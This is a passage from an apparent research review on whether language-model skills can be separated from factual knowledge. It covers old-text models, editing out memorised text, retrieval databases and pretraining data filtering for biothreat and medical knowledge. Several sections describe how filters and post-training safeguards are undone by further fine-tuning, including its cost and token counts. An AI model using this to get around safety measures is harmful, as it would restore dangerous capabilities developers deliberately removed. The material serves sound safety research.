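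Even with only 100 million tokens of text, when the baseline had to train on the same text repeatedly, it reached a lower loss than any network that used 1%, 5% or 10% of its budget on abstract data. This is consistent with the gains at 100 million tokens in the additive comparison, because there the abstract phase didn't count against the budget.

The longest runs trained an 881-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens. Replacing 1% of those tokens with brackets or automata improved neither the loss nor the average score on 22 benchmarks. The baseline averaged 0.263, the model trained with automata 0.264 and the model trained with brackets 0.262, on a scale where guessing scores about 0 and perfect answers score 1.

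The data schedule may be part of the problem, since networks lose their ability to predict abstract data once training switches to text. Mixing abstract data into every batch prevented this loss but did not clearly improve results on English. Stern and colleagues did not tune those runs, so mixing may help more than their results show.

### How far the two studies disagree

Much of the apparent contradiction comes from whether studies count the bracket tokens against the training budget. If brackets no longer help when added to the full amount of text, they can't help when they replace some of it. The results that do conflict come from experiments that kept the full amount of text. Stern and colleagues found no improvement in loss at one billion tokens of text with the best initialisation, while Yamaguchi and colleagues found higher benchmark scores after 21 to 100 billion.

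The second result also holds up fairly well when computation is equal. The control trained on ordinary text for the extra 500 steps used about as much computation as the bracket model and scored about one point lower. Stern and colleagues object that such controls reset the optimizer, which disadvantages text, but this can hardly account for a full point. On Marin, doubling the text from 21 to 42 billion tokens raised the 3-billion-parameter baseline by 3.7 points. At that rate, 5% more text should add less than 0.3 points even without a reset, and the control gained 0.2.

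The choice of measure explains more, because average loss can hide an improvement on rare tokens. Suppose one token in a hundred can be predicted only from a distant passage, and training on brackets lowers the loss on those tokens by 0.2 bits. The average loss then falls by 0.002 bits per token, or 0.0005 bits per byte at four bytes per token. This is about as much as the loss varied between seeds in the smaller compute-matched runs. A benchmark of such cases could still show a clear improvement. Shinnick and colleagues had already found that training on stacks improved answers to multi-step questions without lowering the loss on text.

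Yamaguchi and colleagues don't report a comparison of validation loss, so their models may show the same pattern. However, six of their ten benchmarks are also in the suite of 22 on which brackets made no difference. Scores on that suite varied by almost 0.01 between seeds, so the test could have missed a gain of one point, but probably not a much larger one.

A better initialisation scheme or learning rate could improve the baseline and shrink the gain. Three seeds can't rule this out, because Yamaguchi and colleagues used one training recipe throughout and never varied the initialisation. Their baseline probably doesn't share the flaw in the automaton experiment, where the initialisation had a standard deviation of 1. Their models use the same table for the embeddings and the output layer, so a standard deviation that large would produce enormous output scores.

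An experiment with a one-billion-parameter model could settle the question. On Marin, brackets raised the score of a model this size by 2.0 points. Researchers would train the model with and without brackets, from both the original initialisation and the best one they can find, and tune the learning rate separately for each of the four cases. With three seeds per case, this takes twelve runs of 21 billion tokens each. In three more runs, they could spend the computation used for brackets on text instead, without resetting the optimizer.

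Every run would need scores on the ten benchmarks and a validation loss, with a separate loss for words that repeat something from much earlier in the text. If the two-point gain disappears with the better initialisation, training on brackets was only compensating for a poor one. If the gain remains while the overall loss stays the same, the model learns a real skill from the brackets that doesn't show up in the average loss.

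### Ordinary text in every experiment

Neither outcome would show that a model can become capable without content, because brackets made up at most about 5% of the tokens in Yamaguchi and colleagues' runs, and about 1% in the longest run.

Only some of the smallest additive experiments used more abstract data than text. In one, Stern and colleagues trained a network on a billion tokens of brackets and then on 100 million tokens of text. It scored 0.046 on the suite of 22 benchmarks, compared with 0.042 without the brackets, a difference well within the noise. A network of the same size trained on a billion tokens of text alone scored 0.110. This shows that brackets are far from replacing text, but it doesn't prove that content made the difference, because text also has much richer structure than brackets do.

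Yamaguchi and colleagues came closest to withholding ordinary prose when they changed the Marin mixture for a 3-billion-parameter model. Raising the share of mathematics from 1.3% to 17% left the gain from practice with brackets at about two points, so mathematics doesn't make brackets redundant. Removing all web text, leaving only code and mathematics, reduced the gain to 0.2 points, so the practice had almost no measurable benefit without prose. The benchmarks are in English, though, and may have missed much of what a model trained on hardly any prose had learned.

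The benefits extended to factual questions. On school science questions with no passage to consult, the 3-billion-parameter models trained on brackets and then Marin scored 2.1 points higher on average over three seeds. Brackets contain no science, so these models must have learned more from the same text or made better use of what they learned. Either effect works against the aim of using abstract data to keep knowledge out of a model.

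## Whether facts and skills come apart in trained models

Trained models provide other evidence on whether a model could be competent without world knowledge. One was trained on hundreds of billions of words, almost none of them written after 1930. Researchers have removed memorised text from another and moved other models' facts into a database. If skills depend on facts, all of these models should be less skilled.

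### A model that stops at 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions published before 1931. They also trained a second model, with the same design and amount of computation, on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages.

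Talkie and its twin did about equally well on tests of language understanding and numeracy. Talkie did worse on knowledge questions, but many of those questions concerned things nobody knew in 1930, and leaving them out roughly halved the gap. A model can evidently learn language understanding and numeracy without training on web pages. But old books are also full of facts, so although the comparison shows that these skills don't depend on one particular set of facts, they might still depend on learning some facts.

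Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest of the gap comes from the mix of subjects and from scanning errors, since software had to transcribe every page from paper. They report a separate experiment in which models learned only 30% as efficiently from conventional machine transcriptions as from human ones, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Such errors may well hurt a model's knowledge of facts more than its skills. A model can learn English word order despite some garbled lines because every sentence shows it, but a minor politician's name may appear only a few times.

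Some later facts also leaked into the corpus, which can happen when a document has the wrong date or a modern editor's introduction. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the larger one learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

Programming is a harder test, because talkie's corpus was meant to contain nothing about digital computers. Levine and colleagues tested a series of old-text models and their modern twins on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, with a few sample functions in the prompt. An exercise counted as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. The old-text models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with scale. All of the old-text models' correct solutions were one-line programs or small changes to one of the samples. When one prompt included a function that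 encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

That mostly requires finding and copying, elementary skills that abstract data can teach, and some understanding of what it means to undo an operation. Any general ability the model gained from 260 billion tokens of English didn't make up for the absence of programs in its training data.

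Talkie looks worse in outside tests than in the comparison with its twin. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) introduce a similar model, TypewriterLM, and compare it with talkie and two models trained on modern text. Their tests include ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, which involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a short scene. Random guessing would score about 25% on either.

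| Model | Parameters | Text up to | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | HellaSwag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 2019 | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

Talkie has eight times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL but scores only one point higher on HellaSwag. Qwen3-4B easily beats Talkie with less than a third of the parameters, though it was trained on far more text. It is hard to say how much of Talkie's low score reflects weaker reasoning. As Luo and colleagues point out, a historical model can also fail a modern test because it doesn't know the language and situations in it.

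Talkie doesn't clearly do better on questions about the past either. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent earlier periods, the newest reasoning models score above 90% on knowledge questions and on filling in missing words. Talkie's conversational version has trouble even filling in missing words, apparently because of its tuning.

A larger model could help separate the effects of old text from those of limited training. Levine and colleagues planned to release one comparable to GPT-3 in summer 2026, but in September *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still described talkie as one of the largest models of its kind.

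### How much room facts take

One argument for a small model with few facts is that facts take up space. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated that a language model can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A birth date in the last 200 years is one of about 73,000 possibilities, so storing it takes about 16 bits (log₂ 73,000), or eight parameters. A "cognitive core" with a billion parameters could hold about 125 million birth dates if it held nothing else.

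So a small model can still store a lot of specialised knowledge. If a specialised field consists of 300,000 important facts and each takes 100 bits, the whole field needs 30 million bits, or 1.5% of the core's capacity. Developers who want a model of this size to lack those facts have to keep them out deliberately.

If facts take up space and skills mostly don't, larger models should gain more in recall than in reasoning. Yang, Gao and Wu looked for this pattern in 15 open-weight models in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*. They had the models answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, first immediately and then after reasoning in writing. They treated the immediate score as a measure of knowledge, and the change after written reasoning as a measure of reasoning.

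In Alibaba's Qwen series, going from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters raised the immediate score from 53.9% to 79.5%. Written reasoning lowered the smallest model's score by 3.9 points and raised the largest model's by 1.5. By this measure, scale added about 26 points of knowledge and 5 points of reasoning.

The method is crude, because a network can do some reasoning before it writes its first word. Also, a model that gets 80% right immediately has few mistakes left for reasoning to correct. But even as a share of those mistakes, corrections rose only from 30% in the smallest model to 34% in the largest. The share of correct answers that reasoning made wrong changed more, falling from 33% in the smallest model to 7% in the largest.

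Written reasoning raised scores most in mathematics, by an average of 19 points across the 15 models. It slightly lowered the average score in history and politics, which makes sense if the mistakes there come from missing facts.

### Cutting out memorised text

None of this shows whether facts and skills use different parameters. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the AI interpretability company Goodfire searched OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for parts that only help it recite particular passages.

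The method relies on curvature, meaning how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. A direction that the model uses for a single memorised passage has very high curvature for that passage and is flat for everything else. In an invented example with 1,000 texts, such a direction has a curvature of 100 for one text and 0 for the other 999, so its average is 0.1. A direction that helps with every text, with a curvature of 1 for each, has an average of 1. Directions that the model uses for many texts can therefore have higher average curvature than those it uses for one memorised passage.

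The edit has four steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of training text through the model. At each weight matrix in the MLP layers, record the activations that come in and the gradients that come back.
2. Find the main directions in both sets of records. Each pair of one gradient direction and one activation direction corresponds to a component of the weight matrix. Its average curvature is roughly λᵢμⱼ, where λᵢ measures the strength of the gradient direction and μⱼ that of the activation direction.
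3. Rank the components by this product, and keep them from the top down until they account for 60% of the total.
4. Set all the other components to zero. Merullo and colleagues did this in only three layers.

Before the edit, the model completed almost all of a set of memorised training passages word for word, and afterwards it completed 3.4%. The table shows how much of its original score the edited model kept on different kinds of task.

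| Task | Share of the original score kept |
| --- | --- |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the answer in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit left logic and reading almost intact but impaired recall. This is some of the best evidence that a trained model stores its facts and its skills at least partly in different places. But the edit also made the model worse at predicting text in general, raising perplexity on a broad sample from 19.0 to 22.8.

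Arithmetic doesn't fit a simple division between facts and skills. The rules of addition work for any numbers, yet the edit damaged arithmetic more than factual recall. In one problem, the edited model correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, using the same words as the original model, but then gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model either had memorised the sums or needs narrowly used directions for exact calculation. Ruis and colleagues found that documents containing the relevant sums had little influence on their models' arithmetic, which counts somewhat against memorisation, but they studied different models.

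The effect also varied among facts: accuracy hardly changed for common types, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for the chief executives of companies. The edit apparently separates what the model uses often from what it uses rarely, which only partly matches the division between skills and facts. Using it to remove knowledge would also remove some arithmetic ability and leave many well-known facts in place.

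### Moving facts into a database

A cleaner approach might be to stop the facts from entering the weights in the first place. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained models to look up specific facts in a database. Their procedure was:

1. GPT-4o, a large model from OpenAI, marks the facts in 1,000 documents. A smaller model learns from these examples and, after some filtering, marks the facts in a Wikipedia corpus of 3 billion tokens.
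2. Each fact goes into the database as an entity, a relation and a value, such as "Napoleon", "birth date" and "August 15, 1769". The database contains 54.6 million of these.
3. The training text gets a lookup, with its result, just before each fact. A sentence about Napoleon's birth therefore contains a query, then the date from the database, and then the date again as part of the sentence.
4. The model learns to predict everything except the values that came from the database.
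5. In use, the model writes a query, a program inserts the value of the closest matching entry, and the model continues its sentence.

If V is the set of positions with values from the database, the training loss is

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens), summed over all positions t not in V

An ordinary model that hasn't learned Napoleon's birth date incurs a loss of about 16 bits when it predicts the date, and training adjusts its weights to store it. With the lookup, the date already appears a few tokens earlier. The leftover V tokens add nothing to the loss, and once the model has learned to copy, the date in the sentence adds almost nothing, so there is little training signal to store the fact in the weights.

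The estimate of two bits per parameter shows why this could help a small model. The largest model in the study had 382 million parameters, enough to store about 764 million bits. Even if it used all of them for the 54.6 million facts and none for English, it would have only 14 bits per fact, fewer than a birth date needs.

Zhao and colleagues compared their model with one of the same size trained on the same text without lookups, and with Llama 2, a much larger model. They tested the factual accuracy of biographies the models wrote, and had the models complete statements with a missing fact.

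| Model | Biographies | Missing facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, 382 million parameters | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| With the database | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| The same model with the database off | 12.8% | 38.5% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 34.0% | 60.5% |

With its database, the small model performed nearly as well as a model about 18 times its size. It did about as well as its ordinary counterpart on five tests of general language understanding, so learning fewer facts did not visibly hurt its performance on those tests.

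The separation is far from complete, however. With the database off, the model still supplied 38.5% of the missing facts, about three-quarters of the ordinary model's score. Some of these answers must be good guesses. One statement begins "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian", and a model can suggest "actor" without having learned anything about Sahni. But Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights. Their database covers only three-part facts about named entities. Explanations of why bridges collapse or how to repair them stay in the ordinary text, and the model learns them in the usual way.

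The method also has practical drawbacks. Someone has to mark up the corpus, and every lookup adds tokens in both training and use. The closest match in the database may also be the wrong one. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026), whose model also picks a single fact for each question, reports that wrong matches become more likely as the store of facts grows.

Later work has improved the lookups. In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the model search with a vector instead of a written query. Their 360-million-parameter model had lower perplexity than models pretrained on 40 times as much data. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, it did about as well as GPT-4o mini and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

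*Search From the Start* (2026) adds searches to ordinary pretraining documents, so that the model practises searching from the beginning. With search, a 400-million-parameter model answered questions better on average than SmolLM3-3B did without it, although its pretraining took about 6,700 times less computation. The result shows that a small model can use outside facts well, but it isn't a comparison of reasoning, because only one of the models could look things up.

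### Separate weights for separate topics

In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) kept facts in parameters but gave each topic a separate set. They sorted 3.2 billion documents into 16 groups by similarity. They then divided each group into 16 smaller ones and repeated this until they had four levels, with 65,536 groups at the lowest. Each group can have its own block of parameters. For any document or question, the system finds the matching group at each level and adds those groups' blocks to a small "anchor" model that is always in use.

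In training, each document changes only the anchor and its own blocks. If the groups were equal in size, a bottom-level block would change once for every 65,536 changes to the anchor, and only in response to similar documents. This protects rare facts from being overwritten.

The benefit is clearest for the atomic numbers of the chemical elements. An ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters gave the correct number for only 17% of the elements that appeared least often in its training text. Adding memory blocks equal to about 10% of its size raised this to 83%. Lack of space can't explain the ordinary model's low score, because the atomic numbers of all 118 elements, at about 7 bits each, would fit into some 400 parameters storing two bits each. Pouransari and colleagues attribute the low score to forgetting, because in an ordinary model every document on every other subject changes the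 same weights.

Memory blocks raised an anchor model's average score from 34.1% to 40.3% on a group of tests that require specific knowledge. The anchor had 160 million parameters, and each question used only about a tenth as many extra parameters from a bank of 4.6 billion. Training the anchor together with the bank took less than 1.7 times as much computation as training the anchor alone.

Unlike the database method, this one still rewards memorisation, because every fact counts towards the loss and the anchor can learn any of them. Pouransari and colleagues intend the anchor to keep common knowledge as well as reasoning.

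The blocks probably contain skills as well as facts, since the system sorts documents by topic. A geometry block would learn how to calculate a slope along with the names of famous geometers. If reasoning consists largely of methods for particular kinds of problem, as the results of Ruis and colleagues suggest, some of those methods will end up in the memory bank. Removing a block could then remove a skill along with the facts.

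### Small models and their teachers

Further training can also improve reasoning without improving recall. The models Yang and colleagues tested include an ordinary Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and QwQ, a model of the same size with extra training in written reasoning. On immediate answers, QwQ scored slightly lower than the ordinary model (77.7% vs. 79.5%). After written reasoning, QwQ scored higher (85.6% vs. 81.1%) and corrected 55% of its initial mistakes, while the ordinary model corrected 34%. But QwQ had already been through ordinary pretraining, so this only shows that reasoning can improve after a model has learned the facts.

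In *SWE-PreTrain*, Chai (2026) trained models without general pretraining, using only 1.76 million sessions in which AI agents used tools, mostly to work on software. Each model made one pass through the data, about 63 billion tokens. Chai then tested the models on 91 of the easier tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, with one attempt at each. The smallest model, with 22.8 million parameters outside its embeddings, solved three tasks, and the largest, with 905 million, solved 34.

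In one task, a function for merging datasets returned the original dataset's attributes instead of a copy, so changing the merged data also changed the original. The smallest model fixed this in 25 steps, which included reading the project's recent history and opening the right part of the file. The bug report had suggested making a copy, so the model didn't have to find the solution itself. Chai also checked that none of the problem descriptions or official fixes were in the training data.

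Talkie is hundreds of times larger than Chai's models and was trained on four times as many tokens, but the old-text models could write only one-line programs. The comparison is loose because the tests differ, but it suggests that programming skill comes mostly from training on text about programming, as the content side would expect. Yet Chai's models could fix software even though they had little opportunity to learn history or geography. A skill seems easier to separate from the facts of other fields than from those of its own.

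The sessions are records of other agents at work, and coding agents normally run on large models trained on much of the public web, although Chai describes the method as training without a teacher. A record shows which file the agent opened first, which line it treated as the likely fault and how it tested the repair. The small model can learn these habits without training on the web text that probably produced them. Zhao and colleagues also relied on a model with broad world knowledge, using GPT-4o to supply examples of which facts belonged in the database.

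A compact model can therefore be good at a demanding task while having little other knowledge, at least if it was trained on examples from a larger model. Testing whether it could learn the task without that help would require training sessions that were not written by a model with broad world knowledge, and nobody has yet built an agent that could produce them.

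## Removing one field of knowledge from the training data

A developer worried about one dangerous field can train a model on ordinary text about everything else and leave out only the text that teaches that field. This is more modest than withholding all world knowledge, and the developer doesn't need to know whether competence comes from structure or from content. Even if reasoning is a store of methods learned from particular cases, the model still has the cases from every other field. The results from talkie and from Chai's software models are encouraging because they suggest that a skill depends mostly on text from its own field.

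Removing a field of knowledge from the training data matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. A company that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse dangerous questions and screen what users send, though people keep finding ways around these measures. In its summary of *Deep Ignorance*, a large study of data filtering, EleutherAI argues that such measures could only work while users have to go through an interface the company monitors.

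### From a topic to a tested model

Studies of data filtering follow roughly the same procedure:

1. The researchers choose a forget domain, the field that the model should not learn. Everything else is the retain domain. They pay special attention to the closest neighbouring field, such as biology if the forget domain is medicine.
2. They label a sample of text, usually with the help of a large language model, and train a small classifier on these labels. The small classifier then scores the whole corpus, which would cost too much with the large model.
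3. They remove everything that scores above a threshold. A low threshold catches more of the forget domain but also discards more harmless text.
4. They train one model from scratch on the filtered corpus and a baseline on the full corpus, with the same amount of computation.
5. They test both models on both domains.
6. They train the filtered model further on text from the forget domain, and measure how much it needs to catch up with the baseline.

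The last step is there because a model can contain knowledge that tests don't reveal. Unlearning methods, which try to erase a field from a trained model, can make the model do badly on tests of that field. But a few hundred steps of further training usually bring the knowledge back, so most of it was probably still in the parameters.

### Biological threats in a 6.9-billion-parameter model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their forget domain was knowledge related to biological threats, which they measured with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

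O'Brien and colleagues filtered the pretraining corpus in two stages. They first used a large language model to compile a blocklist of technical terms from research papers on the topic. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the corpus, passed without further checks. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then scored the rest. Because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little, they discarded any document that the classifier scored as more than about 1% likely to belong to the forget domain. Building and running the filter took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

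Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, and the last 50 billion came from a more specialised mixture. Some versions of the filter skipped the classifier and rejected everything the blocklist caught.

| Filter | Biothreat test, multiple choice | Biothreat test, answers rated separately | General tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
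| Blocklist, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Random guessing scores about 25% on either biothreat test. When the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the filters removed nearly all of the baseline's advantage over guessing. On ordinary multiple choice, they left half of the advantage or slightly more. Part of the remaining advantage may be test-taking skill, because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP-Bio. O'Brien and colleagues excluded the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but subtler clues may remain.

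The general score hardly changed. It averages four tests of school and professional subjects, physical common sense, everyday scenes and predicting the last word of a passage. The apparent gains in the last two rows come mostly from the last-word test. Judging by these tests, a model can lack knowledge of this field and be about as capable elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues warn that their filters removed a lot of text (8.4% of the pretraining documents for the blocklist alone) and may have had effects that standard tests don't cover.

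The filtered models also resisted further training on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' biothreat scores, but it quickly disabled the safeguards added after training.

The 305 million tokens are less than 0.06% of what the model had already trained on. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing the filter would take less than $100 of computing for someone who already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues accept that computation is no real obstacle, but expect getting the text to be the main difficulty. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though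 they are deliberately harmless.

Filtering did not stop the models from using knowledge supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models and the baseline both did well. Filtering had removed facts, but not the general ability to find and use material in a prompt. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's processing of a topic, did prevent the models from using the abstracts. But no defence or combination of defences worked when the models had both further training and the abstracts.

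O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false documents about the topic, hoping that a misinformed model would be harder to correct than an ignorant one. Fine-tuning on these documents often raised the biothreat scores, probably because it made the models more familiar with the vocabulary, which helps in guessing, without giving them coherent false beliefs.

### Filtering words instead of documents

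Removing whole documents is imprecise because a document about one field can contain passages about another. When OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English web pages, the model learned some French from short quotations in English text. Similarly, a farming page about vaccine-producing sweet potatoes can teach a model some medicine.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens rather than whole documents. They chose medicine as the field to remove because models small enough for their budget can learn some medicine but nothing really dangerous. In their corpus of educational web pages, 77% of the documents contained medical tokens. Their document classifier marked only 18% of the documents as medical, and half of the tokens in those documents were not medical. Filtering by document would therefore leave a lot of medicine in the corpus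 and remove a lot of other text.

Labelling single tokens is harder than labelling documents. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They selected 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if at least two of these responded strongly to it, or if one responded at all and a neighbouring token was already labelled medical. The second condition helps to label whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", where only "catheter" is obviously medical.

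They then trained a 224-million-parameter classifier on these labels and ran it over the corpus. The classifier reads the text on both sides of a token, because later words may show that "virus" means a computer virus. During pretraining, they either kept the medical tokens in the text but excluded them from the loss, or replaced them with a placeholder.

At the same loss on medical text, filtering tokens hurt performance on biology less than filtering documents did. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, one Indian and one American. They did about as well as the baseline on science and the humanities, though models trained with token filtering were slightly worse in biology.

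A judge model rated the answers to health questions from models trained with token filtering as correct only a tenth to a twentieth as often as the baseline's. Asked how adults get botulism, one model gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Another, asked how to tell a cold from Covid, described a cold as a lack of heat, usually below 10°C. That answer is grammatical, and it is reasonable given the only meaning of "cold" the model had learned.

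### The 7,000-fold slowdown

Rathi and Radford found that replacing medical tokens slowed the learning of medicine 7,000-fold in their largest model, which has 1.8 billion parameters. That is, an unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 as much computation to reach the same loss on medical text.

The figure is easier to grasp as a model size. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, and Rathi and Radford trained their models on an amount of text suited to their size. Assuming the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a model with N parameters needs

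C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

The filtered model has 1.8 billion parameters but predicts medical text about as well as an ordinary model with about 22 million. Computation grows with the square of the model's size, so 7,000 times less computation means a model about 84 times smaller (the square root of 7,000), and 1.816 billion divided by 84 is about 22 million.

However, the smallest unfiltered model had 61 million parameters. By the same formula, it used about (61/1,816)², or 1/890, as much computation as the largest. A slowdown of 7,000-fold is outside that range, so it seems to depend on extending the baseline's trend line to models that Rathi and Radford didn't train. They describe the calculation as interpolation and list a network with 13 million parameters, but they mention using that network only as a classifier. A safer statement is that the filtered model was worse at medical text than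 an unfiltered model with 61 million parameters, which is still a slowdown of more than 890-fold. The slowdown for document filtering, about 30-fold, corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters, well within the tested range.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Developers may still want a model to decline questions about a field removed from its training data, such as social media, instead of inventing answers. Earlier work gave reason to doubt that this would work, since models trained on smaller amounts of toxic text were worse at recognising toxicity. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer all others, then tested them on new questions of both kinds.

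The model trained with placeholders refused health questions about twice as often as the baseline did, and refused almost no ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford think learning which questions to refuse is easy after token filtering because the model only has to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. Toxic text, by contrast, consists mostly of familiar words.

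This explanation also implies that the filtered models should have trouble distinguishing texts on neurology from texts on infectious disease, and tests confirmed that they did. A developer could teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but probably not to refuse questions about one branch of medicine while answering questions about another.

### Steering a field into removable parameters

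Every classifier misses some documents it should remove and flags some it should keep. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the documents in the field being removed, but that only 44% of the documents it flags belong to that field. Developers can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

Shilov and colleagues propose keeping the text and controlling where the model stores what it learns. This is known as knowledge localisation. They reserve a small part of every layer for the forget domain, for example one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units, and treat three groups of text differently:

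- On text that clearly belongs to the forget domain, the model uses all its parameters to make predictions, but training changes only the reserved ones.
- On some of the text from the retain domain, the reserved parameters are off, so the model learns to manage without them.
- On everything else, including any forget text that the classifier missed, training proceeds as usual and can change every parameter.

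After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

The method still works when some documents from the forget domain are unlabelled, because the reserved parameters soon specialise in that domain. In one experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. The reserved parameters already handled Spanish when the model was trained on an unlabelled Spanish story, so the story mostly changed those parameters.

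They measured how much Spanish leaked into the rest of the model. With a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore 0.965/144, or about 0.7%. With data filtering, the leakage is 100% by definition, because a model learns from a missed document as it would from any other. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

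With perfect labels, filtering removed Spanish at least as well as localisation and left the model better at English. But localisation removed more Spanish than filtering whenever the labels missed any Spanish documents. With 1% missed, the localised model was about as good at English as the filtered model had been 80% of the way through training.

A second experiment trained a 254-million-parameter model on the whole of Wikipedia, with biology as the forget domain and articles labelled by Wikipedia's own software. Shilov and colleagues compared localisation with a narrow filter, which removed the biology articles, and a broad one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. Localisation left the model worse at biology than either filter did. The model was better at the neighbouring subjects than with the broad filter, but worse than with the narrow one. Localisation reduced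 general knowledge by as much as losing about 5% of the training computation would.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea by giving each field its own module. Their 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Deleting a module had about the same effect as filtering that field out of the training data from the start, and when only part of the data was labeled, it removed far more of the knowledge than filtering did. A developer could include the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and delete it for the public. The modular model needed only one training run to produce the five versions in their experiment, whereas filtering would require five.

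### How much label errors matter

Rathi and Radford tested the effect of label errors by randomly flipping some of their classifier's labels. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by lowering the threshold and removing far more text, since even a poor classifier removes a larger share of the medical text than of other text. Removing more text made the models worse at everything, although larger models came closer to performing poorly on medicine while still performing well in general.

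Filtering also has to start early. When Rathi and Radford started filtering only after 40% of training, the slowdown in medicine was about ten times smaller.

Three groups found that filtering has more effect on larger models: Rathi and Radford with up to 1.8 billion parameters, Roland and colleagues with up to 5 billion, and Maiwald and colleagues with protein models of up to 3 billion. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grows with model size, but larger filtered models can still perform better on the removed subject than smaller ones. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data and tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations in such proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model's score rose by 0.196, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with experiments, and the filtered model's score rose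 by 0.071. So a developer can't assume that a filter that kept a small model from learning a subject will do the same for a model a thousand times larger, especially if larger models learn more from the few documents that slip through.

### How quickly further training restores a field

The amount of further training needed to undo a filter varies widely between studies. In Shilov and colleagues' study, the model trained with the narrow filter caught up with the baseline in biology after 85 million tokens, while the model trained with the broad filter and the localised model each needed 92 million. A model that had learned biology and then gone through a standard unlearning method needed only 13 million.

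In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used a model four times as large, with medicine as the forget domain, and it caught up with its baseline after only 0.1 million tokens. The two baselines probably explain most of this difference. Shilov and colleagues' baseline was trained on about 137 million tokens of Wikipedia biology and tested on more of the same, while Glarou and Jaggi's was trained on educational web pages and tested on research articles. A little training on research articles may teach a model their style, and so lower its loss on them considerably, without teaching it much medicine. Neither figure is comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which tested models on answering questions.

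Comparisons within a study are more informative. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of the corpus and also used some of them as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting these documents. The table gives their results for models with about a billion parameters. The middle columns show how much each method raised the loss on the correct answers to test questions, compared with no filtering.

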